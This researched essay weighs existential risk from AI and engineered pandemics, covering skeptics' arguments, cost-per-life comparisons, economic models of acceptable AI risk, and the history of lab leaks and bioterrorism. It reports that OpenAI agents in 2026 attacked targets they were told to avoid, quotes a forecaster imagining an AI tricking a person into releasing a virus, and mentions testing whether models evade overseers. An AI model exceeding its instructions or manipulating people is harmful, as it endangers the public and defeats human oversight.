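Reassuring findings in this field also go out of date quickly. In December 2024, a review by researchers at several universities and companies concluded that existing models posed no immediate risk. By the following April, according to *how to solve ai biosecurity*, OpenAI had decided that its models were close to giving real help to bioterrorists. A finding about current models is poor evidence about the next ones, though OpenAI's decision doesn't prove the review wrong about the models it covered.

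### From a bad pandemic to billions of deaths

In *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series on his blog Reflective Altruism, the Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad criticizes a different weakness in the argument. He accepts that pandemics can be terrible, but he argues that people move too easily from a pandemic that kills millions to one that threatens humanity's survival. The second, he says, would have to reach scattered and isolated populations and keep killing while governments and the public did everything they could to stop it. He looked for the evidence behind the best-known estimates, including Ord's 1 in 30, and found very little that would lead a neutral reader to numbers so high.

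In an essay excerpted in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, the biologist Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on computers, accepts that an AI-designed agent might kill hundreds or a couple of thousand people. But he is confident that nobody need worry about one killing millions for at least a few decades. His main reason is that deadlier viruses generally spread less well. Seasonal flu passes easily between people, for example, but the much deadlier bird flu so far does not. Wilke thinks COVID-19 was close to the worst possible combination of deadliness and spread, because it killed many people but was mild enough in others for them to ignore it and pass it on.

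In *Is there a ‘10%’ chance AI kills us all*, Prasad (2026) adds that a lethal engineered virus would mutate, and that milder, more contagious variants would tend to displace it, as Omicron displaced earlier forms of COVID-19.

These tendencies have exceptions. Untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, yet it spread around the world. Smith's example is the Americas, where diseases from Europe and Africa may have killed around 90 percent of the population, though that took several diseases and more than a century, and war and forced labour made it worse. He also argues that evolution's failure to produce something is weak evidence that people can't, since nature never produced the wheel.

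The most direct reply came from Kevin Esvelt, an evolutionary engineer at MIT. In a post on X in September 2026, he asked colleagues to "not casually assert with confidence that nothing biological could bring down civilization". He conceded that AI is not yet capable enough and that any single design might fail, but he fears that an attacker could make many attempts. He argued that vaccines would reliably fail against an attacker who could produce a great many immune-evading variants, and that synthesis screening, the checks that DNA makers run on orders, is currently far too weak. He also said he had already learned from a chatbot about a kind of biological weapon he hadn't known was possible.

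Outsiders can't check that last claim, because Esvelt rightly doesn't describe the weapon. This problem affects the whole debate, since Thorstad can reasonably discount evidence he can't see, but biologists who found a real route to catastrophe would have good reason not to publish it. Esvelt is at least not an indiscriminate alarmist. Wain-Hobson reports in *Anthropic Park 2* that when Anthropic disclosed that same month that users had sought its model's help with dangerous pathogens and toxins, Esvelt said none of it was evidence of an imminent attack.

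His appeal refutes the claim that catastrophe is impossible, which few of the biologists make explicitly. It doesn't show that the chance is above 1 in 2,000 per decade. Thorstad may well put it lower, and if he is right, the chance of preventing 5 billion deaths isn't enough on its own to justify spending the full $300 billion on pandemic measures.

Shulman and Thornley's separate argument from COVID-19 remains, and even Wilke regards a pandemic of that kind as realistic. He recommends defences including surveillance for new pathogens, faster vaccine development and cleaner indoor air. Shulman and Thornley's package also includes the first two.

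Arguments that human extinction is unlikely weaken the case based on people alive today even less. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer argues that AI could not easily cause extinction. He is probably right, since even a plague that killed almost everyone now living, 99.99 percent of 8.3 billion people, would leave 830,000 survivors.

### AI as a normal technology

The fullest sceptical account of AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades and with people still in charge.

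Their first argument is that a new method takes time to affect the world, because somebody has to build a product from it, organisations have to adopt it, and people have to rearrange their work around it. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a widely used tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make institutions cautious, which gives them time to correct mistakes.

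Their second argument is that even a very intelligent system can do only what its access to money, machines and networks allows, and that people decide how much access to give it. People can also monitor the system, limit its permissions, require human approval for important actions and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will trust a system with major tasks only after it has proved reliable on minor ones. They would put most of the defences against misuse outside the model. An email filter, for example, stops a fraudulent message no matter who or what wrote it.

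Slow adoption protects less against misuse than against accidents in ordinary business, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt AI. Loss of control could also begin inside an AI company, which can use a new system as soon as it exists. And people don't always use the controls they have. Honigsbaum (2026) recounts in *Regulate or die!* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks in 2026 on targets they had instructions to leave alone. This shows that a leading developer can fail to control its systems, though not that control is impossible.

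In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the disagreement by publishing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three forecasters who expect far faster change. All five agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend, and that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance therefore depends partly on their forecast that such AI won't arrive soon. Thomas Larsen, one of the three forecasters, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he could easily imagine a much smarter system tricking a person into building and releasing a virus.

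Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, is far more dismissive. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He has long held that language models, which learn mostly from text, won't lead to human-level intelligence. Some of his examples have not held up. In 2022 he said that no such model, however large, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but models soon answered that question correctly. His broader claim about language models could still be right. But he expects other kinds of AI to reach human level eventually, and says that engineers will build them with goals and guardrails that keep them under control. If he is right about language models, the danger will come later, but only the guardrails would remove it, and nobody has yet built them for the kind of AI he expects.

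Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is a persistent critic of language models and considers their reasoning unreliable. He nevertheless signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. These positions are consistent, because people may put an unreliable system in charge of something important.

### When nobody can give a number

Honigsbaum notes that experts' estimates of the chance of AI exterminating humanity range from 1 to 50 percent. Prasad finds it hard to say whether the chance of a disaster such as AI launching every nuclear weapon is 10 percent, 1 percent or less than 0.00001 percent. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that such estimates vary so widely because they rest on personal judgement. A forecaster can estimate a probability from how often similar events have happened or from a well-tested theory of what causes the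 event, but human extinction through AI has no close precedents and no such theory. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think governments should not base policy on these estimates.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims, unlike religious ones, have to be open to disproof. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, says that "AI" is too vague a term to name a hazard and thinks more mundane harms are far more likely.

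Khlaaf's standard is fair for people who claim that extinction is the most likely outcome. It is less suited to a claim that the chance is 1 percent, because no single outcome could disprove that, or a claim of 1 in a million. Some parts of the scenario can be tested, such as whether models help novices in a laboratory or evade their overseers' controls. As for Benthall's point, a harm that is a hundred times more likely than a catastrophe can still matter less if it is a million times smaller.

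Not knowing how large the risk is does not justify treating it as zero. A person who can't choose between Prasad's three figures should act as if the risk were substantial, because the high figures dominate any average. Someone who says that nobody can estimate the risk, but acts as though it were negligible, has implicitly estimated that it is close to zero.

The claim is a bigger problem for Shulman and Thornley's arithmetic, because that arithmetic depends on how far their measures would reduce the risk, which is harder to estimate than the risk itself. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning policies that would be useful across many possible futures. Better pandemic surveillance and closer monitoring of AI systems easily qualify. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk, as Jones recommends, is much harder to defend this way, because his argument depends on numbers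 that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has.

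## The view that present people have better uses for the money, or more to gain from AI

Someone can accept all of Ord's estimates and still reject what Shulman and Thornley conclude from them. Prevention competes for money with other ways of saving people alive today, some of which are very cheap. AI might also save an enormous number of lives, in which case slowing it down could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

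### What it costs to save a life

In 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated how much a donor would have to spend on each danger to save one life, giving no weight to people not yet born. He divided the cost of a programme by the number of deaths it should prevent:

cost per life saved = cost of the programme ÷ (people alive × size of the risk × share of the risk removed)

For AI, he took an old estimate from 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would remove 1 percent of the risk, and assumed the spending would last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. With Ord's estimate of a 10 percent risk and a population of 8 billion, that would prevent 8 million expected deaths, or one for every $375.

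For pathogens, Lifland started from a published estimate that $250 billion would remove 1 percent of the risk. Combined with Ord's 3 percent estimate of the risk, that comes to about $104,000 per life saved. Because the published estimate was deliberately conservative, Lifland made it about a hundred times more favourable and settled on $1,000 per life.

Lifland compared these with $4,500, the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate at the time of the cost of saving a life through programmes such as malaria nets. GiveWell's later estimates have also been in the thousands of dollars. Taken at face value, the figures make AI work 12 times as cost-effective as malaria nets, but Lifland thought such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. He concluded that the options were roughly level, and that anyone who strongly prefers work on existential risk probably needs to care about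 future people too.

The ranking changes easily. In this table, the third to fifth rows are not Lifland's, but they use his formula.

| Assumptions | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Malaria nets and similar programmes (GiveWell, 2022) | $4,500 |
| AI, Lifland's estimate | $375 |
| AI, if the risk is 1 percent instead of 10 | $3,750 |
| AI, if extra money achieves a tenth as much | $3,750 |
| AI, if both are true | $37,500 |
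| Pathogens, Lifland's best guess | $1,000 |
| Pathogens, without his hundredfold adjustment | $104,000 |

The most important of these inputs for a donor is probably how much extra money achieves. Spending on AI safety has grown since 2022, so a new donor's money probably achieves less now than it would have then. If returns have fallen to a tenth of Lifland's figure, AI work is only slightly cheaper per life saved than malaria nets, and if they have fallen to a hundredth, nets are much cheaper.

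Lifland's formula also assumes that everyone alive today is exposed to a full century of risk. A typical person has about 40 years left, so if the danger is spread evenly over the century, they will live through less than half of it. Adjusting for this raises the AI figure from $375 to about $940. The victims would be older, on average, than the small children malaria kills, so each would lose fewer years of life. Both adjustments matter much less to someone who expects the danger within 20 years.

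Lifland also answered Scott Alexander, who had expected $30 million to cut the chance of apocalypse by much more than one in a million. At a rate of one in a million per $30 million, a cut of 0.01 percentage points would cost $3 billion. Some donors had proposed paying between $100 million and $1 billion for a cut of that size, so the rate Alexander expected to beat easily was within a factor of three of the most they would pay. Their range also reflects only what they were willing to pay, and is no evidence that anyone can deliver the cut at that price.

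### Why governments and donors can disagree

Shulman and Thornley's package passes an American cost-benefit test, but on the same estimates of risk, a donor could save lives for less money with malaria nets, at $4,500 a life. On their cautious figures, the package costs $400 billion and saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, or $80,000 a life. On the figures they find more reasonable, it costs $16,000 a life. The arithmetic here is not theirs.

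The package passes the American test because that test uses a much higher price per life saved. A benefit of $646 billion from saving 5 million lives worldwide is about $129,000 per life, nearly 30 times what GiveWell's charities need to save one.

The AI measures could still meet the donor's standard. They cost $10 billion, and to match malaria nets they would have to cut the risk of losing 5 billion people by about 0.044 percentage points. That is one twenty-fourth of the AI risk this decade on Ord's estimates, a demanding target but not an absurd one. The pandemic measures cost $300 billion and would need a cut of 1.3 points, more than four times the entire pandemic risk that Ord's estimate implies for the decade. They would still fall short if smaller pandemics were included. If a pandemic like COVID-19 comes once a century and kills 20 million people, preventing all of them would save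 2 million lives a decade in expectation, while the measures need to save 67 million. A donor could still find individual biosecurity projects that save lives more cheaply than malaria nets, without funding the whole package.

Malaria nets would do badly in the American test because it counts only Americans, and nets save almost none. But for a donor who cares equally about everyone alive, nets are a better use of money than the package as a whole. Lifland's comparison is therefore a good objection to telling such a donor that existential risk is obviously the best cause, but it does little to weaken the argument that governments should spend more.

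### Growth against the risk of extinction

AI brings a different trade-off, because it might kill people but might also make them rich. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked how much risk a society should accept for that wealth. He assumed that AI would either raise economic growth to 10 percent a year or kill everyone, with a one-time risk of extinction at the start.

The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a utility function, which converts consumption into wellbeing. The function's curvature measures how fast the value falls. With a curvature of 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so unlimited wealth would be worth only twice as much as the first doubling.

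With log utility, Jones found that society should accept up to a 33 percent chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2 or 3, the limit drops to 2 percent or less, because people who already live well gain little from consuming more and lose a great deal if they die.

The limit goes back up to about 25 percent, even with a curvature of 3, if AI also halves death rates. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra goods do, and this reasoning treats dying of AI as no different from dying of cancer. As an illustration, with inputs that are not Jones's, suppose that people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year and value each future year 1 percent less than the one before. Their remaining life is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years of present life. Halving the death rate raises that to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years, and a 25 percent chance of immediate death brings it back to 50.

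### Surgery for a fatal condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about AI, has taken this reasoning furthest. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) likens deploying superintelligence to a dangerous operation being considered by a patient with severe heart disease, an analogy he prefers to the common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now living will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

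He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence therefore lengthens the average life if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97.1 percent. If AI adds only 20 years, the limit is 33.3 percent.

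Doubts about the medicine do less damage to this argument than one might expect. If a safe superintelligence had only a 1 in 10 chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise changed nothing, the average would still be 176 years and the limit 77 percent. Valuing distant years less does more damage. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, Bostrom's own formula gives a limit of about 44 percent. (Neither figure is stated in his paper, though the second agrees with his tables.)

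Bostrom also considers a version in which people are averse to gambling with their lives. He admits that few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. But the risk-aversion parameter he chooses, 0.26, is so low that a person with those preferences would still take the gamble if the chance of death were roughly 40 percent. He takes the value from studies in health economics, which seem a poor guide to a gamble with everybody's life.

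### A planner who would almost never take the risk

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) are at the other extreme. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year and AI-driven growth of 30 percent with some chance of immediate extinction. With a utility curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner develops AI only if the risk is below 0.28 percent. (One sentence in the paper misprints this as 0.0028 percent.) With log utility and everything else the same, the limit is 45 percent.

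| Model | Benefit of AI | Curvature | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 10% growth | 1 (log) | 33% |
| Jones | 10% growth | 2 or 3 | 2% or less |
| Jones | 10% growth, death rates halved | 3 | 25% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth | 1 (log) | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth | 1.5 | 0.28% |
| Bostrom | 20 extra years of life | none | 33% |
| Bostrom | Lives of 1,400 years | none | 97% |
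| Bostrom, with a 3% discount rate | Lives of 1,400 years | none | 44% |

Most of the disagreement is about what people would gain from AI. If the gain is money, the acceptable risk depends almost entirely on curvature (how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer), and a fairly ordinary curvature makes even small risks unacceptable. Curvature hardly matters if people would gain much longer lives. Growiec and Prettner leave longer lives out of their main calculations. They accept that medical gains would favour taking the risk, but point out that AI could also raise the death rate from other causes, for example by designing pathogens.

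Discounting the future favours caution in Bostrom's basic model because it reduces the value of a 1,400-year life. It also reduces the value of future wealth, so an impatient planner with log utility accepts less risk than a patient one. Growiec and Prettner's planner also looks ahead for ever and so counts people who aren't yet born, whereas Bostrom counts only people alive now.

The 0.28 percent figure is much less robust than it looks. In Growiec and Prettner's model, life has zero value at a subsistence level of consumption, and their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. (This check is not theirs.) The ratio appears to compare annual consumption in dollars with a subsistence level of one dollar a year, which nobody could live on. At that ratio, a single year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption, whereas Jones's $10 million for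 a whole life is worth about 180 years of consumption. If subsistence is $1,000 a year instead, the planner accepts a risk of about 9 percent. More curvature still means less tolerance for risk, but the claim that AI must be almost perfectly safe depends heavily on the subsistence level chosen.

### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Most of these figures compare launching AI now with never launching it. The more realistic choice is when to launch, and the best time depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk.

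In Bostrom's timing model, 2.5 percent of people die of other causes during each year of waiting to launch advanced AI, but waiting also makes the launch safer. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19 percent. Waiting another year would reduce it by nearly 2 percentage points, which is too little to make up for the people who would die in that time. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best delay is only eight months, and at 5 percent it is zero. If waiting did not reduce the risk at all, the best choice in the model would be to launch immediately, even at a 95 percent risk.

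In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years in one case and from 9.4 to 11.3 years in another. The effect is larger if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent of its value a year: the best choice then changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, similarly extended Jones's model by letting a pause improve safety. He later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice in some cases where it was not in the original.

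Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a very capable system, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point, then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. He stresses that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programmes.

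Readers have tended to drop these qualifications. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, by saying that superintelligence could extend lives, "so we should go for it". The statistician Olle Häggström also reads Bostrom as mostly favouring speed, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

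The surgery analogy is weakest on consent, because a patient decides for herself, while launching a superintelligence would commit everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have little to lose by hurrying, while healthy young people have time to wait for a safer system. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision may fall to a few company heads and politicians who seem unusually willing to take risks.

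Living people also want things that a count of life-years leaves out. A comment in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the focus on existing people as one part of a more complicated ethics, but agrees that many of them want the world not to end and their children to be happy. Because people alive today have these wishes, even someone who gives no independent weight to future generations has to count them. These wishes make extinction worse than 8 billion separate deaths, and no version of Bostrom's calculation includes them.

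### What none of this excuses

Even a person who would accept a large risk from AI should want to reduce it. Jones thinks spending about $100 billion a year on reducing AI's existential risk, a third of 1 percent of American GDP, is easy to justify, and he suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. That amount is less than the figure from his spending model, and so easier to defend. Growiec and Prettner call the current underinvestment "colossal".

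Bostrom's model gives impatient people a strong reason to fund safety research, though he doesn't propose a budget. If the risk starts at 50 percent and halves each year instead of falling by a tenth, the best delay shrinks from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 percent to about 3 percent. People would get the benefits sooner and be more likely to survive to enjoy them.

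The argument from AI's benefits also gives no reason to tolerate engineered pandemics, which don't offer the longer lives that AI might. Bostrom himself warns that AI systems just short of superintelligence might spread the ability to make biological weapons, which would make any pause more dangerous. Better defences against pandemics would reduce that danger and leave more time for safety testing. Some precautions, such as restrictions on AI systems that help with biology, could slow medical research, but protective equipment and cleaner indoor air would not.

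## Engineered pathogens: the argument, and the record of accidents and attacks

No disease on record has killed close to 5 billion people, so the fear of engineered pathogens depends on the claim that people could make something much worse than evolution has. Past accidents and attacks give some idea of how often people release dangerous germs, but none of those germs was the kind that worries Ord.

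### Why a designed germ might be worse

Natural selection favours the variants of a germ that leave the most copies of themselves. Killing people doesn't help with that and often gets in the way, since someone who is dead or too ill to leave bed infects fewer others. Evolution has had a very long time to produce germs that spread, but somebody designing a weapon could select for deadliness.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) that no known disease is at once extremely deadly, extremely contagious, hard to treat and able to spread worldwide. But each of these properties exists in nature. Some infections kill nearly everyone who goes untreated, and others reach more than 95 percent of a population. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think evolution is unlikely to combine these extremes, but that biotechnology might.

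They also note that disease has occasionally wiped out a species. Most of the examples are amphibians, and the one mammal is a rat from Christmas Island. Among people, European diseases killed an estimated 98 percent of the Western Abenaki of north-eastern America. These cases show that disease can kill almost all of a population, but they involved small groups in one place, and the Abenaki had neither immunity nor modern medicine.

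The main counter-argument, made by Claus Wilke, is that deadlier viruses generally spread less well. How reassuring this is depends on why it is true. A designer might be able to make a germ both deadly and contagious if such germs are rare only because natural selection hasn't favored the combination. But if they are rare because the illness that kills people also keeps them in bed, so they infect fewer others, a designer faces much the same limit as evolution. Both reasons probably apply, but nobody knows how much each contributes.

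A designer also can't test every variant in real hosts, as evolution does. Nobody can be sure how well a new germ spreads between people without releasing it. After a release, milder variants might displace it, as Prasad expects, but that could take a long time. Omicron appeared about two years into the COVID-19 pandemic, after millions of people had died.

Falling costs make the problem worse by increasing the number of people able to try. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one person in a million would release a pandemic germ if they could. If 5,000 people have the skill and equipment, the chance that any of them would do it is about 1 in 200. If 5 million people have them, we should expect five attempts. The need for tacit knowledge keeps the real group small for now, but AI-designed viruses might eventually make it larger. Millett and Snyder-Beattie expect the group to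 grow as biotechnology becomes more accessible and more people gain experience with it.

### Leaks from laboratories

The 1977 influenza strain is the only known laboratory escape to have spread around the world, unless COVID-19 began with one. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026), the strain appeared in north-east China in May of that year and soon afterwards in the Soviet Union. Many samples had a trait typical of the weakened strains that researchers were then developing for live vaccines. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied there had been an accident, and Western scientists avoided the subject to protect Cold War cooperation. The laboratory explanation became widely accepted only around 2009.

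In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, became the last person known to have died of smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, but how it reached her is still disputed. Her mother also caught smallpox but survived.

In April 1979, workers at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax spores over the surrounding area. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the true figures may be higher because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only thirteen years later. The outbreak didn't keep growing because anthrax hardly ever spreads between people.

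SARS spreads from person to person. In 2004 a graduate student at a virology institute in Beijing caught it even though she didn't work with the virus. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Investigators found that three other researchers at the institute had caught SARS separately, which brought the total to 11 cases. The authorities quarantined 747 people, and the outbreak ended. Laboratory workers in Singapore and Taiwan had caught SARS the year before, without infecting anybody else.

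Dhawan and colleagues list 70 accidental releases between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. They state in their abstract that all 70 caused outbreaks, which doesn't match the count in the text. The list includes events that most people wouldn't think of as laboratory leaks, such as a badly made American polio vaccine that paralysed 164 people and killed 10 in 1955.

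Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) made one of the fullest recent counts, in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*. They found reports of 309 infections among laboratory workers and students, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes. Half the infections came from a single type of salmonella, many of them in teaching laboratories. Most of the escapes caused no known infections, but one gave brucellosis to more than 10,000 people. It came from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, that had used expired disinfectant.

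These counts miss many infections. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections and China for only 11, which probably reflects differences in reporting more than differences in safety. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. Canada does, so its records offer a rough check on the worldwide count. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections in those six years. Blacksell and colleagues found only three Canadian infections in almost 22 years. If Canadian laboratories were about as safe throughout, the worldwide count included perhaps a tenth of the country's cases.

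Most of the missing cases are probably mild, because serious ones are more likely to be published. In the United States, laboratories reported 639 possible releases of dangerous agents between 2004 and 2010. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, 11 of these involved infections, and nobody died or infected anyone else. But a government has more reason to hide a serious accident than a minor one, and the Soviet Union hid the one at Sverdlovsk.

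COVID-19 is by far the largest uncertainty in this record. The World Health Organization's advisory group on the pandemic's origins considers spread from animals the best-supported explanation, but it can't exclude a laboratory accident because it hasn't received all the information it requested. If the pandemic did begin in a laboratory, it adds many millions of deaths to the toll from accidents.

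### Attacks by states and terrorists

Eleven countries ran offensive biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, according to the histories that Millett and Snyder-Beattie draw on. The same histories record 18 cases of use, or possible use, between 1915 and 2000. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns, among the worst, caused an average of about 330 casualties each, and one started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. The Soviet programme lasted until 1992, two decades after the treaty banning such weapons, and worked on making agents deadlier and harder to treat.

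Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to build a weapon capable of ending humanity. This isn't surprising, since a contagious weapon might also kill the attacker's own population. They worry that a government might want one as a deterrent, especially if the treaty banning biological weapons broke down.

Terrorists have achieved much less. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a 2015 risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which recorded 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, including some threats and hoaxes. Only one of them killed anybody. *From pandemics to preparedness* reports 33 attacks between 1970 and 2019, probably because it uses a different definition of an attack.

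The one deadly incident was the mailing of anthrax letters in 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five of them. (Millett and Snyder-Beattie give 17 infections, which seems to be the number who survived.) The US Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. Some people still dispute this, but if the department is right, the only deadly attack in the count came from an expert with access to the material. The sender also chose a germ that doesn't spread from person to person, and some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, so he was probably not trying to kill as many people as he could.

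Millett and Snyder-Beattie say the cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted biological weapons to bring about human extinction, and that another group, R.I.S.E., hoped to protect nature by killing most of humanity. Aum had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use germs failed. It killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with nerve gas, a chemical weapon. So a few people do want to cause mass death, but so far they have not been able to.

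### Estimating a rate from no cases

Laboratory leaks keep happening, and most terrorist attacks with germs have failed or stayed small. But no engineered pandemic has been confirmed, so nobody can calculate from past cases how often to expect one.

Scientists have been able to alter genes deliberately since the early 1970s, and no engineered pandemic has occurred in the half century since. If the chance of one had been 6 percent a year throughout, the world would have had only about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 50 years without one. A constant annual risk much above 6 percent is therefore hard to believe.

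The same 50 years provide almost no evidence about the much lower rates that people argue over. Ord's estimate of 3 percent a century is about 0.03 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of 50 years without such a catastrophe was 98.5 percent, compared with 99.98 percent if the true risk is a hundred times smaller. Because those chances are so close, the lack of a catastrophe so far is only very weak evidence against Ord's estimate. Earlier decades are also a poor guide if many more people will soon be able to make dangerous germs.

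Another approach is to build an estimate from its parts. The Gryphon assessment put the chance that American research on potential pandemic germs accidentally causes a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 percent a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse, then multiply by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of such research. This gives a worldwide range of 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. Shulman and Thornley put the risk of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 at about 1 percent a year. Research would barely change that risk at the bottom of the range and would nearly double it at the top.

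Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe, a number they admit is "somewhat arbitrary". The resulting risk, at most about one in a million per year, can't be more reliable than that guess.

### Stretching the record with a power law

Their other method uses a pattern in the sizes of wars and terrorist attacks. Small ones are common and large ones are rare, but the large ones become rarer at a steady rate instead of suddenly stopping. Statisticians call this a power law, and it is an example of a heavy-tailed distribution, one in which extreme events are much more likely than a bell curve would suggest. For terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use this formula:

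chance that an attack kills at least *x* people = *x*^(−0.5)

Attacks that kill ten times as many people are about three times rarer. For 5 billion deaths, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 70,000 per attack. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would lead to extinction, which puts the risk at about 1.4 in a million per year. A similar calculation for biological warfare adds 0.5 in a million.

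An attack ten times as deadly is only a third as likely, so the biggest attacks account for most of the expected deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that biosecurity money should go mainly towards preventing the worst cases.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures are still very low. Combined, their inputs give about a 1 in 5,000 chance of extinction per century, far below Ord's 1 in 30 for existential catastrophe. They also give about a 1 in 5,000 chance per decade of an attack that kills 5 billion people. That is below the 1 in 2,000 at which Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures could pay for themselves just by preventing such attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie don't combine their inputs in these ways, but they reach a similar result when they largely leave out future generations. On the power-law estimate, their proposed spending costs between $110,000 and $500,000 per year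 of life saved, which is worse value than ordinary American health care.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the formula "naive", and there are good reasons to distrust it. The deadliest terrorist attack with a germ in their data killed five people, so applying the formula to 5 billion deaths means extending it a billionfold. Small errors grow large over that range. An attack of that size would be nine times less likely if the exponent were −0.6 instead of −0.5, and nine times more likely if it were −0.4.

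The formula also fits the biological record badly. It assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but 41 of the 42 recorded incidents killed nobody. If the formula were right, about 13 of the 42 should have killed ten or more people, and none did. Counting only deadly attacks would make the terrorism estimate roughly 40 times lower. (None of these checks comes from Millett and Snyder-Beattie.)

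The deeper objection is that the sizes of attacks with germs that don't spread between people, such as anthrax, are very little guide to the sizes of attacks with contagious ones. A germ that doesn't spread can kill only the people it reaches directly, while a contagious one can go on killing long after the attack. The estimate could therefore be too low or too high. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think it is too low, because a formula fitted to past data leaves out the spread of better technology, which they consider the main source of future risk.

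Anyone who believes an estimate like Ord's must therefore be relying on a judgement about future biotechnology. That judgement may be right, but past attacks can't confirm it.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria, which don't exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and known life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Two of the 38, writing in Think Global Health, say scientists might be able to build one within 10 to 30 years.

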